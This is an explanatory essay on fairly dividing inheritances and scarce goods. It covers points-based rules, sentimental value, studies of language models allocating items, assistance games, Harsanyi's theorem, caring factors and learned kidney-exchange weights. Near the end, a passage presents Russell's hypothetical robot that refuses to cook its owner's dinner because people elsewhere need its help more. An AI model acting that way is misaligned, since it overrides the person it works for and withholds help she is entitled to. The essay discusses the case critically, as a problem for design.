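Ana's points measure only how much she values the coat relative to the piano and the car, so putting more points on it than Ben did doesn't mean she wants it more than he does. Suppose Ben needs the car to get to work and the coat to keep warm. He has to split his points between them, while Ana, who needs neither, can put half of hers on the coat as a keepsake. An heir who needs many things has fewer points for each, and can lose those things to heirs who are each strongly attached to just one.

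Ben might also have written down 40 points if he had a wardrobe full of coats and merely liked this one. As with Yaari and Bar-Hillel's fruit, a rule that uses only the numbers has to treat Ben the same way in both cases.

Ben needs a coat, which the family could buy for 80 dollars, but Ana is attached to their father's coat and could not replace it. The family could therefore take 80 dollars out of the estate to buy Ben a coat before anyone writes down their valuations, and then divide everything else by whichever rule they like. Ben would then have a warm coat regardless of how highly Ana valued their father's.

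This only works when money can buy a substitute. If Ana and Ben were snowed in with one coat, Ben should wear it, however many points Ana had given it.

### What money cannot replace

Ana priced the coat at 300 dollars, but according to Fletcher, it doesn't follow that 300 dollars would replace it. If a person would give up a keepsake for some amount of another good, this shows only that she values more than one thing, which is also why she may regret the exchange afterwards.

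A more sophisticated sceptic could say that a keepsake is a means of honouring the dead, so Ana should be happy to exchange the coat for a large donation to a charity her father supported. Fletcher accepts that people might make such an exchange, but he thinks they could still reasonably regret losing the object, even knowing that they had honoured their relative more. He takes this as a sign that the object had a value of its own. The sceptic could reply that wearing a man's coat honours him in a way that a donation cannot. This may be a good reply in value theory, but it makes little difference to dividing an estate, because it also implies that the coat is irreplaceable.

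Ana's bid may also understate her attachment, because people often ask more to give up something than they would pay to get it.

Another of Fletcher's points bears on the worry that people could cultivate expensive tastes to other people's disadvantage. He argues that we don't seem able to create sentimental value deliberately. It arises from a relationship or an experience we had for other reasons. Ana could lie about her attachment, but she could not easily have cultivated it to win the coat.

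Attachments can still be bad for the people who have them. Fletcher mentions someone who keeps living in a house that she loves but cannot afford without hardship. Points methods give such attachments full weight. An heir who puts 90 of her 100 points on the family home may well get it and then be unable to afford to heat it.

*Sentimental Value and Its Influence on Hedonic Adaptation* (Yang and Galak, 2015) reports seven studies of how quickly people's enjoyment of their possessions fades. It fades more slowly for things with sentimental value. The enjoyment people get from an object's features declines in either case, but the value they get from its associations typically does not. A division with equal points on the day may therefore not stay equal. Ben's pleasure in the car will probably wear off sooner than Ana's pleasure in the coat, though he will still need the car to get to work.

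### Real divisions

Pratt and Zeckhauser wrote about the heirlooms of one real family in *The Fair and Efficient Division of the Winsor Family Silver* (1990). Much more data comes from Spliddit, a website that computes divisions of goods, rent and tasks. To divide goods there, each person splits 1,000 points among the items, and the site applies the product rule.

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, used 4,835 of these divisions. They left out another 460 in which every possible division would have given somebody zero points. According to an earlier version of their study, *Don't Try This at Home*, about 68 per cent of the Spliddit divisions involved three people, 28 per cent involved two, and 63 per cent involved exactly six goods. It would be surprising if so many families had exactly six things to divide, so some users may just have been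 trying out the site.

People do not always like the results. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* describes a study by Lee and Baykal (2017) in which participants found divisions they had reached by discussion fairer than those computed by Spliddit. In later work by Lee and colleagues (2019), letting people change a computed division made it seem considerably fairer to them, but explaining the procedure and the outcome did not. One reason may be that people can say things in a discussion that they can't express by assigning points. For example, Ben can tell his sister that he has no coat.

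A language model can take a remark like that as input, which is one reason it might divide an inheritance better than a formula would.

### How language models divide goods

Cookson and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave each model a list of people's valuations, told it to allocate the goods "fairly", and asked for the allocation without any reasoning. They used the Spliddit data and also computer-generated cases, which typically had five people and 15 goods.

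They measured fairness by a standard called envy-freeness up to one good. Under this standard, I may envy your share, but not once we remove some single item from it. An allocation that falls short gets a partial score. Suppose Ana had the coat and car and Ben had only the piano. By Ben's points, he has 10 and Ana has 90. If we take away the car, she still has 40, so the allocation scores 10/40, or 25 per cent. They measured efficiency by adding up everyone's points and dividing by the largest total that any allocation could achieve. The average scores were:

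| | Envy-freeness up to one good | Share of the largest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Product rule | 100% | 86% |

When told to be fair, then, the models mostly gave things to whoever had the highest numbers for them. This matters because people's point totals differed in the generated cases. With 15 goods, one person's points might add up to 450 and another's to 1,050. As the researchers widened this gap, the models' fairness scores fell quickly while their totals stayed high. Unlike the product rule, the models treated larger numbers as a sign that a person would benefit more, when that person could equally have been someone who uses big numbers.

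The models were fairer on the Spliddit data. Equal budgets cannot fully explain this, because the models also did better there than on generated cases in which everyone had the same total.

Cookson and colleagues then changed the story around the numbers. In one version, siblings divided heirlooms after a parent's death, and in another, teams in a company divided machines. This made little difference to the allocations. People may be attached to an heirloom, unlike a machine, but the brief description in the prompt did not mention who was attached to what or who needed anything. The test therefore shows that the word "heirloom" is not enough to change a model's behaviour. It did not examine what a model would do if told that one sibling had no coat. The researchers suggest that details such as a history of rivalry between the siblings might make a difference.

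The models did somewhat better when they were given the definition of envy-freeness up to one good and asked for an allocation that satisfied it, but their scores still fell as the gap between budgets grew. When the researchers posed the same task as a purely mathematical problem, with no mention of fairness or goods, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini stayed steady, but Claude still favoured the total. A family that wants a particular rule should therefore specify the mathematics and leave out the word "fair", or, better, run the algorithm. *Don't Try This at Home* concludes that the models were not yet ready to divide goods on their own in the real world.

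### Comparing the models with people

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna compared models with human respondents. They took ten small problems from Herreiner and Puppe's questionnaire and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest allocation, 100 times for each problem. An answer can satisfy several criteria at once, so the rows below do not add up to 100 per cent:

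| | As equal as possible | Envy-free | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7% | 43.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 40.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7% | 51.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9% | 38.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5% | 25.8% | 36.2% |

People and models differed most on equality. People chose the most equal outcome about four times as often as any model did, even though usually only one allocation was that equal and several were envy-free.

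One problem resembles an inheritance with a little cash in it. Three people share three goods and five units of money:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person B | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person C | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If A gets good 1, B gets good 2 and C gets good 3, they value their goods at 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to B brings everyone to 45. C would still rather have A's good, which is worth 50 to him. Giving the money to C instead would remove that envy but leave B at 40. Among human respondents, 55.1 per cent gave the money to B and 12.7 per cent gave it to C. GPT-4o gave it to B in 8 per cent of its answers and Gemini in 2 per cent, while Claude and Llama never did. Knaster's procedure centres on using cash to make up for an uneven division of objects, which these models seldom did.

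The models may have failed to find equal allocations rather than rejected them. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of four or five allocations for each of five problems, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in every problem. Claude did so more than 70 per cent of the time in every problem except the one with money. Gemini and Llama almost never chose it. In their explanations, the models often described handing out goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which rarely leads to an equal result. So it seems safer to ask GPT-4o and Claude to choose between worked-out allocations than to divide the goods from scratch.

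Superficial changes to the prompt also affected the models' answers. Shuffling the order of the goods or the people changed the most common answer for every model except GPT-4o. Requiring a fixed answer format changed the most common answer in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude. In several cases the format pushed models towards giving each good to the highest bidder, perhaps because it made them consider one good at a time. Cookson and colleagues used a similar format, in which the model names a recipient for each object. The format may therefore have produced some of the preference for large totals that they found, so we should be careful about calling that preference the models' view of fairness.

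### Newer models

The models in both studies date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. No one seems to have published a repeat of either experiment with current models. The *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) puts language models in charge of allocating resources, but the recipients are smaller language models that differ in ability. It scores the allocator on return on investment and on how evenly it spreads the benefits, so it doesn't test what happens when people value the same object differently.

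The closest recent work is *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), which tested models including GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played one of four people sharing ten items and judged its own share, but did not divide the items itself. The researchers compared its answers with those of 150 people who had answered the same questions. GPT-5.6-Terra agreed with its human counterpart 61 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the much smaller Phi-4.

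People and models all tended to accept envy-free shares. When a share met only a weaker standard, people accepted it about half the time, while the newer, advanced reasoning models almost never did. If a model like this negotiated for Ana, it might turn down a division that she would have been happy with. As Han and colleagues point out, an exactly fair division of indivisible things often doesn't exist, so somebody has to accept an approximation.

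Some participants also learned how the others valued the shares and could swap with one of them. When a swap would benefit both sides, every model took it more than 80 per cent of the time, while people did so less than half the time. But a substantial fraction of people made swaps that helped somebody else at their own expense, and most of the models never did. Such sacrifices are common in families, and Ana might well make one for Ben. Calling the participants siblings instead of pirates did not systematically change how fair the models found their shares. The researchers deliberately left out need and merit, so their results don't show whether a model would accept less because someone else was cold.

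Cookson and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, though they have not tested the combination. A language model would help describe the problem, for example by identifying goods that can substitute for each other or valuations that are probably mistaken, and a conventional algorithm would then divide the goods. In the coat case, the model could prompt Ben to explain why he gave the coat 40 points, and he could answer that any warm coat would do. The family could add an 80-dollar coat to the list of items, and Ben could move most of his 40 points onto it. Ana would then get her father's coat, Ben would still have a warm one, and neither would have to trust the model to judge what is fair.

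## Proposals for machines that learn what everyone values

The rules for dividing an estate start from numbers the heirs have written down, but a household robot or digital assistant rarely gets such a list. It has to infer people's preferences from their behavior, often while already acting for them. Researchers have a fairly clear account of how this could work for one person, but the task is much harder when the machine acts for two.

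### One person and one machine

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the human's payoff, but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each possible payoff function and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

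Earlier methods also inferred goals from behaviour, but they assumed that the person was pursuing the goal efficiently, as if no robot were there. People don't behave this way when they are teaching. Someone showing a robot how to make coffee will slow down, explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is. The robot should also learn that the person wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself. Petersen repeats Bostrom's example of a machine that has to carry out the values described in an envelope. The machine's goal stays the same even when its beliefs about the contents of the envelope change.

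Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show why teaching matters. A woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. She first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expected her to act this way would conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In general,

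Two staples, then 90 staples = 92 × (1 − θ)

One of each, then 50 of each = 1 + 50 = 51

These are equal when θ = 41/92, or about 0.45. The same reasoning for paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92, so she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. This choice slightly misrepresents what she likes best, but it gets her more of what she wants.

The researchers also ran simulations in which a human steered a robot around a grid and then left it to continue alone. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of goals, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that simply collected the highest reward. The "human" was an algorithm, so the simulations measured how much good teaching could help but did not test whether people teach this way. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan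 and colleagues, 2018) made larger games solvable and relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of both papers, describes the wider appeal of the approach in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A machine that is uncertain about what a person wants has a reason to let her switch it off, because she may have information it lacks. But he lists decisions that affect more than one person as an open problem.

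### When several people teach the same machine

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for several people with different goals. The robot tries to maximise some combination of their payoffs, such as the sum or the payoff of the worst-off person. Someone who is the only person a robot helps gains nothing by misleading it, but when several people share the robot, each cares about their own payoff and so may have a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

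Suppose Ana and Ben share a robot cook. Ben cooks his own lunch for ten days while the robot watches, and it then cooks for both of them for 100 days. If he cooked honestly, he would make stew on seven days and curry on three. Instead he makes stew every day, so that the robot will overestimate how much he wants it. He loses 4 points of enjoyment on each of three days, or 12 in total. If he then enjoys the robot's meals half a point more each day, he gains 50 points. If the robot were going to cook for only 20 days, he would gain only 10 points and would be better off cooking honestly.

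Fickinger and colleagues prove that the problem is general when the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does later. In that case, if a rule doesn't use chance and gives each person a best strategy regardless of what the others do, then either one person decides everything or the robot can choose between only two outcomes. The proof adapts a voting theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard.

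In one simulation, a robot learned from the pooled demonstrations of two simulated people. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when the two people's goals overlapped, but did better by misleading the robot when the first person wanted something the second did not value at all.

However, as in Ben's case, lying has a drawback if people have to live with what they demonstrate. Fickinger and colleagues use this to design a setting in which the robot chooses who gets control next, and people have an incentive to reveal more of their preferences. A few months later, a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), reported a method that avoids the limits set by Gibbard's theorem. People first do some work for their own benefit, and the robot then acts to increase the sum of their payoffs. The method has no dictator, allows more than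 two outcomes and makes honesty each person's best strategy.

These methods address lying, but the robot still needs a way to compare what different people gain. In the setting where people take turns, the researchers assume that each person's payoffs over all the options add up to the same total. This is the equal budget of points again, and it has the same weakness, which is that someone who needs many things has less to put on each.

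### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's valuations. His theorem of 1955 concerns gambles, meaning choices with uncertain outcomes, and it has three main assumptions:

1. Each person has consistent preferences over gambles, so that we can describe the person as maximising the expected value of a utility function.
2. Whoever decides for the group, in our case a machine, also has consistent preferences in this sense.
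3. If everyone in the group is indifferent between two gambles, the machine is indifferent too.

It follows that the machine must be maximising a weighted sum,

W = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

where u₁ is the first person's utility and k₁ is its weight, apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice. If the machine must also prefer whatever everyone prefers, no weight needs to be negative.

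We can see why with two people. Suppose the coat is worth 10 to whichever of Ana and Ben gets it and 0 to the other. Tossing a coin for it gives each of them an expected utility of 5. Now suppose they could instead share the coat, which would be worth 5 to each for certain. Both are indifferent between sharing and the coin toss, so the machine must be too. It therefore has to value the even outcome (5, 5) at the average of the uneven outcomes (10, 0) and (0, 10). A machine that gave extra value to evenness would break one of the assumptions.

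People who care about equality may think one of Harsanyi's assumptions should be rejected, because sharing leaves nobody without a coat, while the coin toss always leaves someone with nothing. The economist Peter Diamond raised another objection in 1967. With equal weights, a machine of this kind would rank tossing a coin no higher than simply giving the coat to Ana, even though the toss gives Ben a chance. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that his utilities already include how bad it is for a person to go cold. If Ben would not risk freezing for a chance at something nicer, his utility for freezing is very low. This answers some of the worry about need, but not Diamond's objection about fair chances.

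The theorem does not determine the weights. If we multiply all of Ana's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, every decision stays the same, so "equal weights" means nothing until someone chooses the units. Harsanyi argued separately that an impartial chooser should weigh people equally, as if the chooser had the same chance of being anyone. But Neuman (2026) notes in *Justice After Identity* that imagining this equal chance does not by itself establish priority for the worst-off. John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but concluded that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. He and Harsanyi differed because they made different assumptions about how to treat risk and compare people.

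Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, is fairly optimistic that a machine could compare the strength of different people's preferences. He concedes that an observer cannot tell from choices alone whether Alice values a lollipop at 1 and a pinprick at −1, or at 1,000 and −1,000. But he suspects that people's scales rarely differ by very large factors. A machine could start with broad assumptions about these scales and narrow them by observation, perhaps with help from neuroscience. It could also use a common measure such as time, comparing a pinprick with five extra minutes of waiting at an airport. However, those five minutes may be much worse for a parent with a crying baby than for someone with a good book.

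Russell also points out that Harsanyi assumed, without saying so, that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the world. He imagines two children. Alice wants to go to the movies and is sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. The robot looking after them can promise the movies if it rains and the beach if it doesn't, and both are pleased.

Suppose Alice thinks the chance of rain is 90 per cent and Bob thinks it is 10 per cent. If their weights start equal and it rains, the machine has to multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to rain, so Alice's preferences now count nine times as much as Bob's. Someone who keeps making poor predictions would gradually lose almost all influence. This follows from satisfying everyone's expectations in advance, but it is hard to accept where need is concerned, because someone with bad information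 about the winter will need a coat just as much when it comes.

### When people care about each other

So far, each person's utility has been a single number. Russell splits it into the person's own intrinsic well-being, which covers such things as shelter, warmth, food and safety, and their concern for other people. With two people, Alice and Bob, this gives

U(Alice) = w(Alice) + C(AB) × w(Bob)

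U(Bob) = w(Bob) + C(BA) × w(Alice)

Here w is intrinsic well-being and C(AB) is a caring factor, the weight Alice gives to a unit of Bob's well-being compared with a unit of her own. If it is zero, Alice is selfish, and if it is negative, she wants Bob to do badly. A robot that maximises the sum of the two utilities maximises

(1 + C(BA)) × w(Alice) + (1 + C(AB)) × w(Bob)

Each person's well-being counts for more if the other cares about them. Suppose Alice is selfish and Bob has a caring factor of 0.5 for her. Alice's well-being then has a weight of 1.5 and Bob's has a weight of 1. If they have 100 units of food to share, and each person's well-being is the square root of the food they get, the robot gives about 69 units to Alice and 31 to Bob.

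Russell anticipates the complaint that Bob gets less because he is nicer. He replies that Bob may still be happier overall, as he is in our example, where Bob's utility is about 9.7 and Alice's is 8.3. Russell also thinks that Bob would resist any transfer of resources from Alice to himself, but this does not follow from the formula in our example. Moving ten units of food back to Bob would raise his utility to about 10.2, and it would be highest if he kept 80 units. The robot gives Alice more than Bob would because it counts her well-being once for her own sake and again because Bob cares about her.

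The same thing happens in larger groups. Suppose Ana and Ben have an aunt, Carol, and a neighbour, Dan, who has no family or friends. Each of the four gives their own welfare a weight of 1, and Ana and Carol also give Ben's a weight of 0.5.

| Whose valuation | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Carol's welfare | Dan's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
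| Carol's | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Dan's | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A machine that adds up these valuations counts Ben's welfare at 2 and Dan's at 1. Suppose it has one spare coat, which would improve Ben's welfare by 10 and Dan's by 15, because Dan's flat is colder. Ben's gain counts as 20 and Dan's as 15, so the machine gives Ben the coat although Dan needs it more. Dan goes without because nobody loves him, even though nobody wishes him harm and the machine gives his valuation the same weight as everyone else's.

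One defense of this is that a coat for Ben pleases more people, since Ana and Carol will worry less, and their relief is worth something. But Dan is just as cold as he would be if he had a sister, and in Scanlon's terms, his claim is more urgent.

Giving everyone the same total weight to distribute does not solve the problem. Ana and Carol would each put two thirds of their weight on themselves and one third on Ben. His welfare would then count at about 1.67, compared with 1 for Dan and 0.67 each for Ana and Carol. The women's concern for Ben now reduces the weight on their own welfare, which seems fairer to Dan. But Ben's gain from the coat counts as 16.7, so he still gets it.

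Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights, so we could try to correct the total by giving Ben's valuation a lower weight. To bring his welfare down to 1 while everyone else keeps full weight, we would have to give his own valuation a weight of zero. The machine would then count Ben's welfare only because other people value it.

### Leaving out external preferences

A more direct remedy is to ignore external preferences, which are preferences about how other people fare. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that counting them undermines the promise that everyone counts equally. He imagined a community in which some people love Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. If the government gives their wish the same weight as any other, Sarah ends up with more influence than her neighbours. If we ignore external preferences, Ben and Dan each count at 1, and Dan gets the coat.

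According to Russell, Harsanyi proposed leaving out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. His reason was that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. In a later essay (1988), he also left out benevolent external preferences.

Russell agrees that designers may put a cautious thumb on the scales against hostile preferences, but he sees a practical difficulty. Envy is common, and it can be hard to separate from concern. Suppose Alice has a caring factor of 0.6 for Bob, but also loses 0.4 points for each point by which his well-being exceeds hers. Her utility is

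w(Alice) + 0.6 × w(Bob) − 0.4 × (w(Bob) − w(Alice)) = 1.4 × w(Alice) + 0.2 × w(Bob)

As long as Bob is better off than she is, she makes the same choices as someone with no envy and a caring factor of 0.2/1.4, or about 0.14. A machine that only observed her choices could not tell whether she had any envy to remove.

Leaving out every external preference causes a larger problem. For example, a mother and her child might have only one meal between them. Eating it would improve the mother's welfare by 4 or the child's by 3, but the mother has a caring factor of 2 for the child, so she values the child's eating it at 6. They both want the child to have the meal. A machine that ignores external preferences compares 4 with 3 and gives the meal to the mother. This violates the principle that a machine should prefer whatever everyone prefers, and it discards a concern that many parents would put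 above any other.

The line between personal and external preferences is also unclear. If Ben froze, Ana would grieve, and her grief would be part of her own well-being. Russell mentions that people dispute whether the two kinds of preference separate neatly, but he sets the question aside. Ana's preference about her father's coat is also hard to classify. It seems personal if she wants to wear the coat because she misses him, but it is at least partly about him if she wants to wear it because he would have hated to see a stranger in it.

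It seems better to use the two kinds of preference at different stages. The machine could count each person's welfare once when it sets their shares, then let people give away what is theirs. Dan would get the spare coat, Ana could spend her own money on one for Ben, and the mother could pass the meal to her child. A machine acting for Ana alone would take her love for her brother into account, while one acting for the whole street would ignore it. Ben might still end up better off than Dan, who has nobody to give him anything, but the machine would not take Dan's share to please Ben's relatives.

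### What people would want if they knew more

These calculations use the valuations that people have now, including mistaken ones. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed instead using what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. In a simple case, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful machine that knows this should give him box B. A superintelligent machine would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. This differs from a majority vote, because a strong and clear wish of a tenth of humanity could block a weak and muddled wish of the majority.

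Yudkowsky would extrapolate from all living human beings. He did not want the programmers, or any other group, to have special control, because everyone else would then have a reason to fight over the machine. This leaves out animals, the dead and people not yet born, whose interests would count only if living people, after reflection, turned out to care about them. Their only protection is therefore external preferences, which Dworkin wanted to exclude. Ana and Ben's father, for example, would have a say in what happens to his coat only through children who care what he would have wanted.

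Philosophers disagree about whether favouring one's family is a bias that clear thinking removes or a response to real reasons. Yudkowsky's procedure would not obviously remove or preserve this partiality, because it extrapolates partly from the people we wish we were. A mother who wishes she were more devoted to her son might become more partial, while someone who admires saints might become less so. A designer who assumed that better-informed people are impartial would be building in an answer that the procedure was supposed to produce.

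Even if every parent remained partial, their wishes would conflict. Ana would want Ben to have the coat, and another sister would want it for her own brother, so the machine could not act on either wish. But the two women might agree on a rule that lets people favour their own families with their own things, and they might also agree that someone like Dan should not freeze. People could therefore stay partial while their partiality affected the machine's behaviour only through rules that everyone accepts. This result is attractive, but it is a guess about what people would think under conditions that nobody knows how to simulate.

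Neuman suggests that existing large language models might offer an impartial standpoint, because they learn from the writing of very many people and have no class, family or nationality of their own. A model might reach a "view from everywhere" by combining many identities, whereas Rawls tried to strip them away. But Neuman allows that a model may only be averaging the opinions in its training data or repeating language that its developers rewarded. A single moderate answer can also hide a split between groups whose values are incompatible. The training data consist of what people wrote, which may be far from what they would want on reflection.

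### Principles and roles

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than to discover which morality is true. He does not think a machine can become ethical just by learning from people's choices, because someone would still have to decide whose choices to use and whether to include those of people who behave very badly. He also warns that the engineering may influence the ethics. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, so it probably suits utilitarianism better than a theory of rights, in which some claims can't easily be added up.

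Gabriel considers three sources of fair principles: values that people from different cultures already share, such as human rights; principles that people would choose without knowing their own position in society; and voting or other methods from social choice theory. The first two would probably help Dan. A right to basic subsistence does not depend on having relatives, and anyone who might turn out to be Dan has a reason to insist on it. But principles that almost everyone can accept tend to be general, so they could guarantee Dan a warm coat without settling which of two children should inherit their father's coat.

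In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. They argue that treating human values as preferences leaves well-known problems unsolved, including how to combine preferences, what to do about antisocial ones and how to infer preferences from behaviour.

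Human jobs already work somewhat like this. An executor follows the will, even if most of the family would prefer that a nephew get the house. A triage nurse treats the sickest patient first, regardless of how many relatives came with the others. A personal shopper buys what the client likes. People in each role understand whose valuations count and when need overrides them, so a machine with a clear role would not need one formula for every case. A machine that hands out coats would avoid the double-counting problem, because its standard could be how cold people are rather than how popular they are. The family's own assistant would still give full weight to a parent's concern for a child.

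Roles may also help with what Russell calls the Somalia problem. In his example, Harriet comes home hungry, and her robot tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need its help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so it would help no one. Russell concludes that the robot needs some loyalty to its owner, perhaps related to what she paid for it, and that society might have to compensate her if it wants the robot to help others. A household role would justify that loyalty, but most of the help would then go to people who can afford robots. People in Somalia would need other machines whose role is to help them, and somebody would have to pay for those machines.

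Existing roles also carry injustices, and new ones, such as an AI companion, have no settled standards. Negotiating a standard with everyone a system affects can also take a great deal of time and effort. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine et al., 2025) suggests that machines should approximate the agreements people would reach, using simple rules in ordinary cases and more careful reasoning when the stakes justify it. This would save time, but the machine would be guessing what people who weren't consulted would have agreed to.

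LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats the choice of whose interests count as a problem of governance. He notes that a system can work well and transparently and still serve one group at the expense of another. In predictive policing, the communities most affected are the least able to get the model corrected. LaCroix therefore wants lasting institutions through which people can contest how a system behaves. Someone would have to be responsible for representing Dan in any negotiation. Otherwise, it could repeat the double-counting problem, since Ben would have two relatives there to speak for him and Dan would have none.

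## Allocation rules learned from the public: donor kidneys and donated food

Two research groups in the United States have learned allocation rules from people's judgements and tested what the rules would do. One group asked members of the public which of two patients should get a donor kidney. The other worked with a food charity in Pittsburgh, where staff, drivers, food donors and recipient organisations each trained a model of their own priorities. Both groups had to decide whose judgements to use and which facts those people could consider, and these decisions matter most to someone like Dan, who has nobody to speak for him.

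### Breaking ties between patients

Many people who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. In a kidney exchange, these patients trade donors. Suppose Omar has blood type A and his wife has type B, while Priya and Tomas both have type B and each has a donor with type A. Omar's wife can give a kidney to either Priya or Tomas, and that person's donor gives one to Omar. Omar gets a kidney either way, but Priya or Tomas has to keep waiting.

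Kidney exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms to search the possible swaps. Often several sets of swaps would help equally many patients, and a basic algorithm picks whichever set it happens to find. Most exchanges also give some patients priority, using weights that a committee chose case by case. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to learn such weights from the public instead.

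They ran two surveys in 2016 and 2017 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, 100 people each named four attributes of patients that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up most often, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against. Health habits such as diet and drug use came next (53 and 5), followed by general health (44 and 9). Only 18 people proposed considering whether a patient had dependents.

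Freedman and colleagues kept the top three categories and dropped the rest. They acknowledge that the survey had used age as an example, which probably led more people to mention it, and that people could only report what occurred to them. Eighteen people mentioned dependents, but the other 82 would not necessarily have objected to considering them.

In the second survey, 289 other people compared fictional patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gives eight profiles and 28 possible pairs, and everyone judged all 28. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers:

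| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

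These scores work as ratios. The model predicts that people will choose the first patient over the second with a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.236), or about 81 per cent. As Freedman and colleagues point out, the ratio only reflects how reliably respondents chose one patient over the other, so it doesn't show that saving the first is more than four times as important.

### What the weights changed

The adapted algorithm uses the scores only to break ties:

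1. It finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney, ignoring age, drinking and cancer.
2. Among all the sets of swaps that help this many patients, it chooses the set with the highest total score.

Freedman and colleagues included the first step because they had never asked anyone to choose between groups of patients, such as two of one kind and three of another. This was wise, because the seven lower scores in the table add up to only about 0.48. An algorithm that just maximised the total score would therefore save one healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank over seven patients, one of each other kind. Nothing the 289 respondents said supported that choice.

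The researchers then simulated five years of an exchange, 20 times with each algorithm. Both algorithms matched about 62 per cent of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched every kind of patient at about this rate, but the adapted one matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring.

Almost all of the difference between the two algorithms affected pairs who were already hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. Under the new rule, a history of heavy drinking could greatly change a type O patient's chance of a transplant, but it would barely change the chance of an equally heavy drinker with type AB.

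The exact scores mattered very little. Freedman and colleagues replaced them with weights that kept the same order but fell in tiny equal steps from 1 to 0.993, and the algorithm matched nearly the same proportions of each kind of patient. When a rule only breaks ties, its designers can largely avoid deciding how much more one patient matters than another. The rule still depends on the order, and therefore on whom the researchers asked and what they told those people.

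Freedman and colleagues described the work as a proof of concept and advised against using their weights in a real exchange. They said a real system would need finer categories than "30" and "70", medical advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission, and the involvement of patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) used the same team's data to account for differences between respondents. Several of the original researchers later tested whether the answers were reliable enough to build on.

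### Asking the same question twenty times

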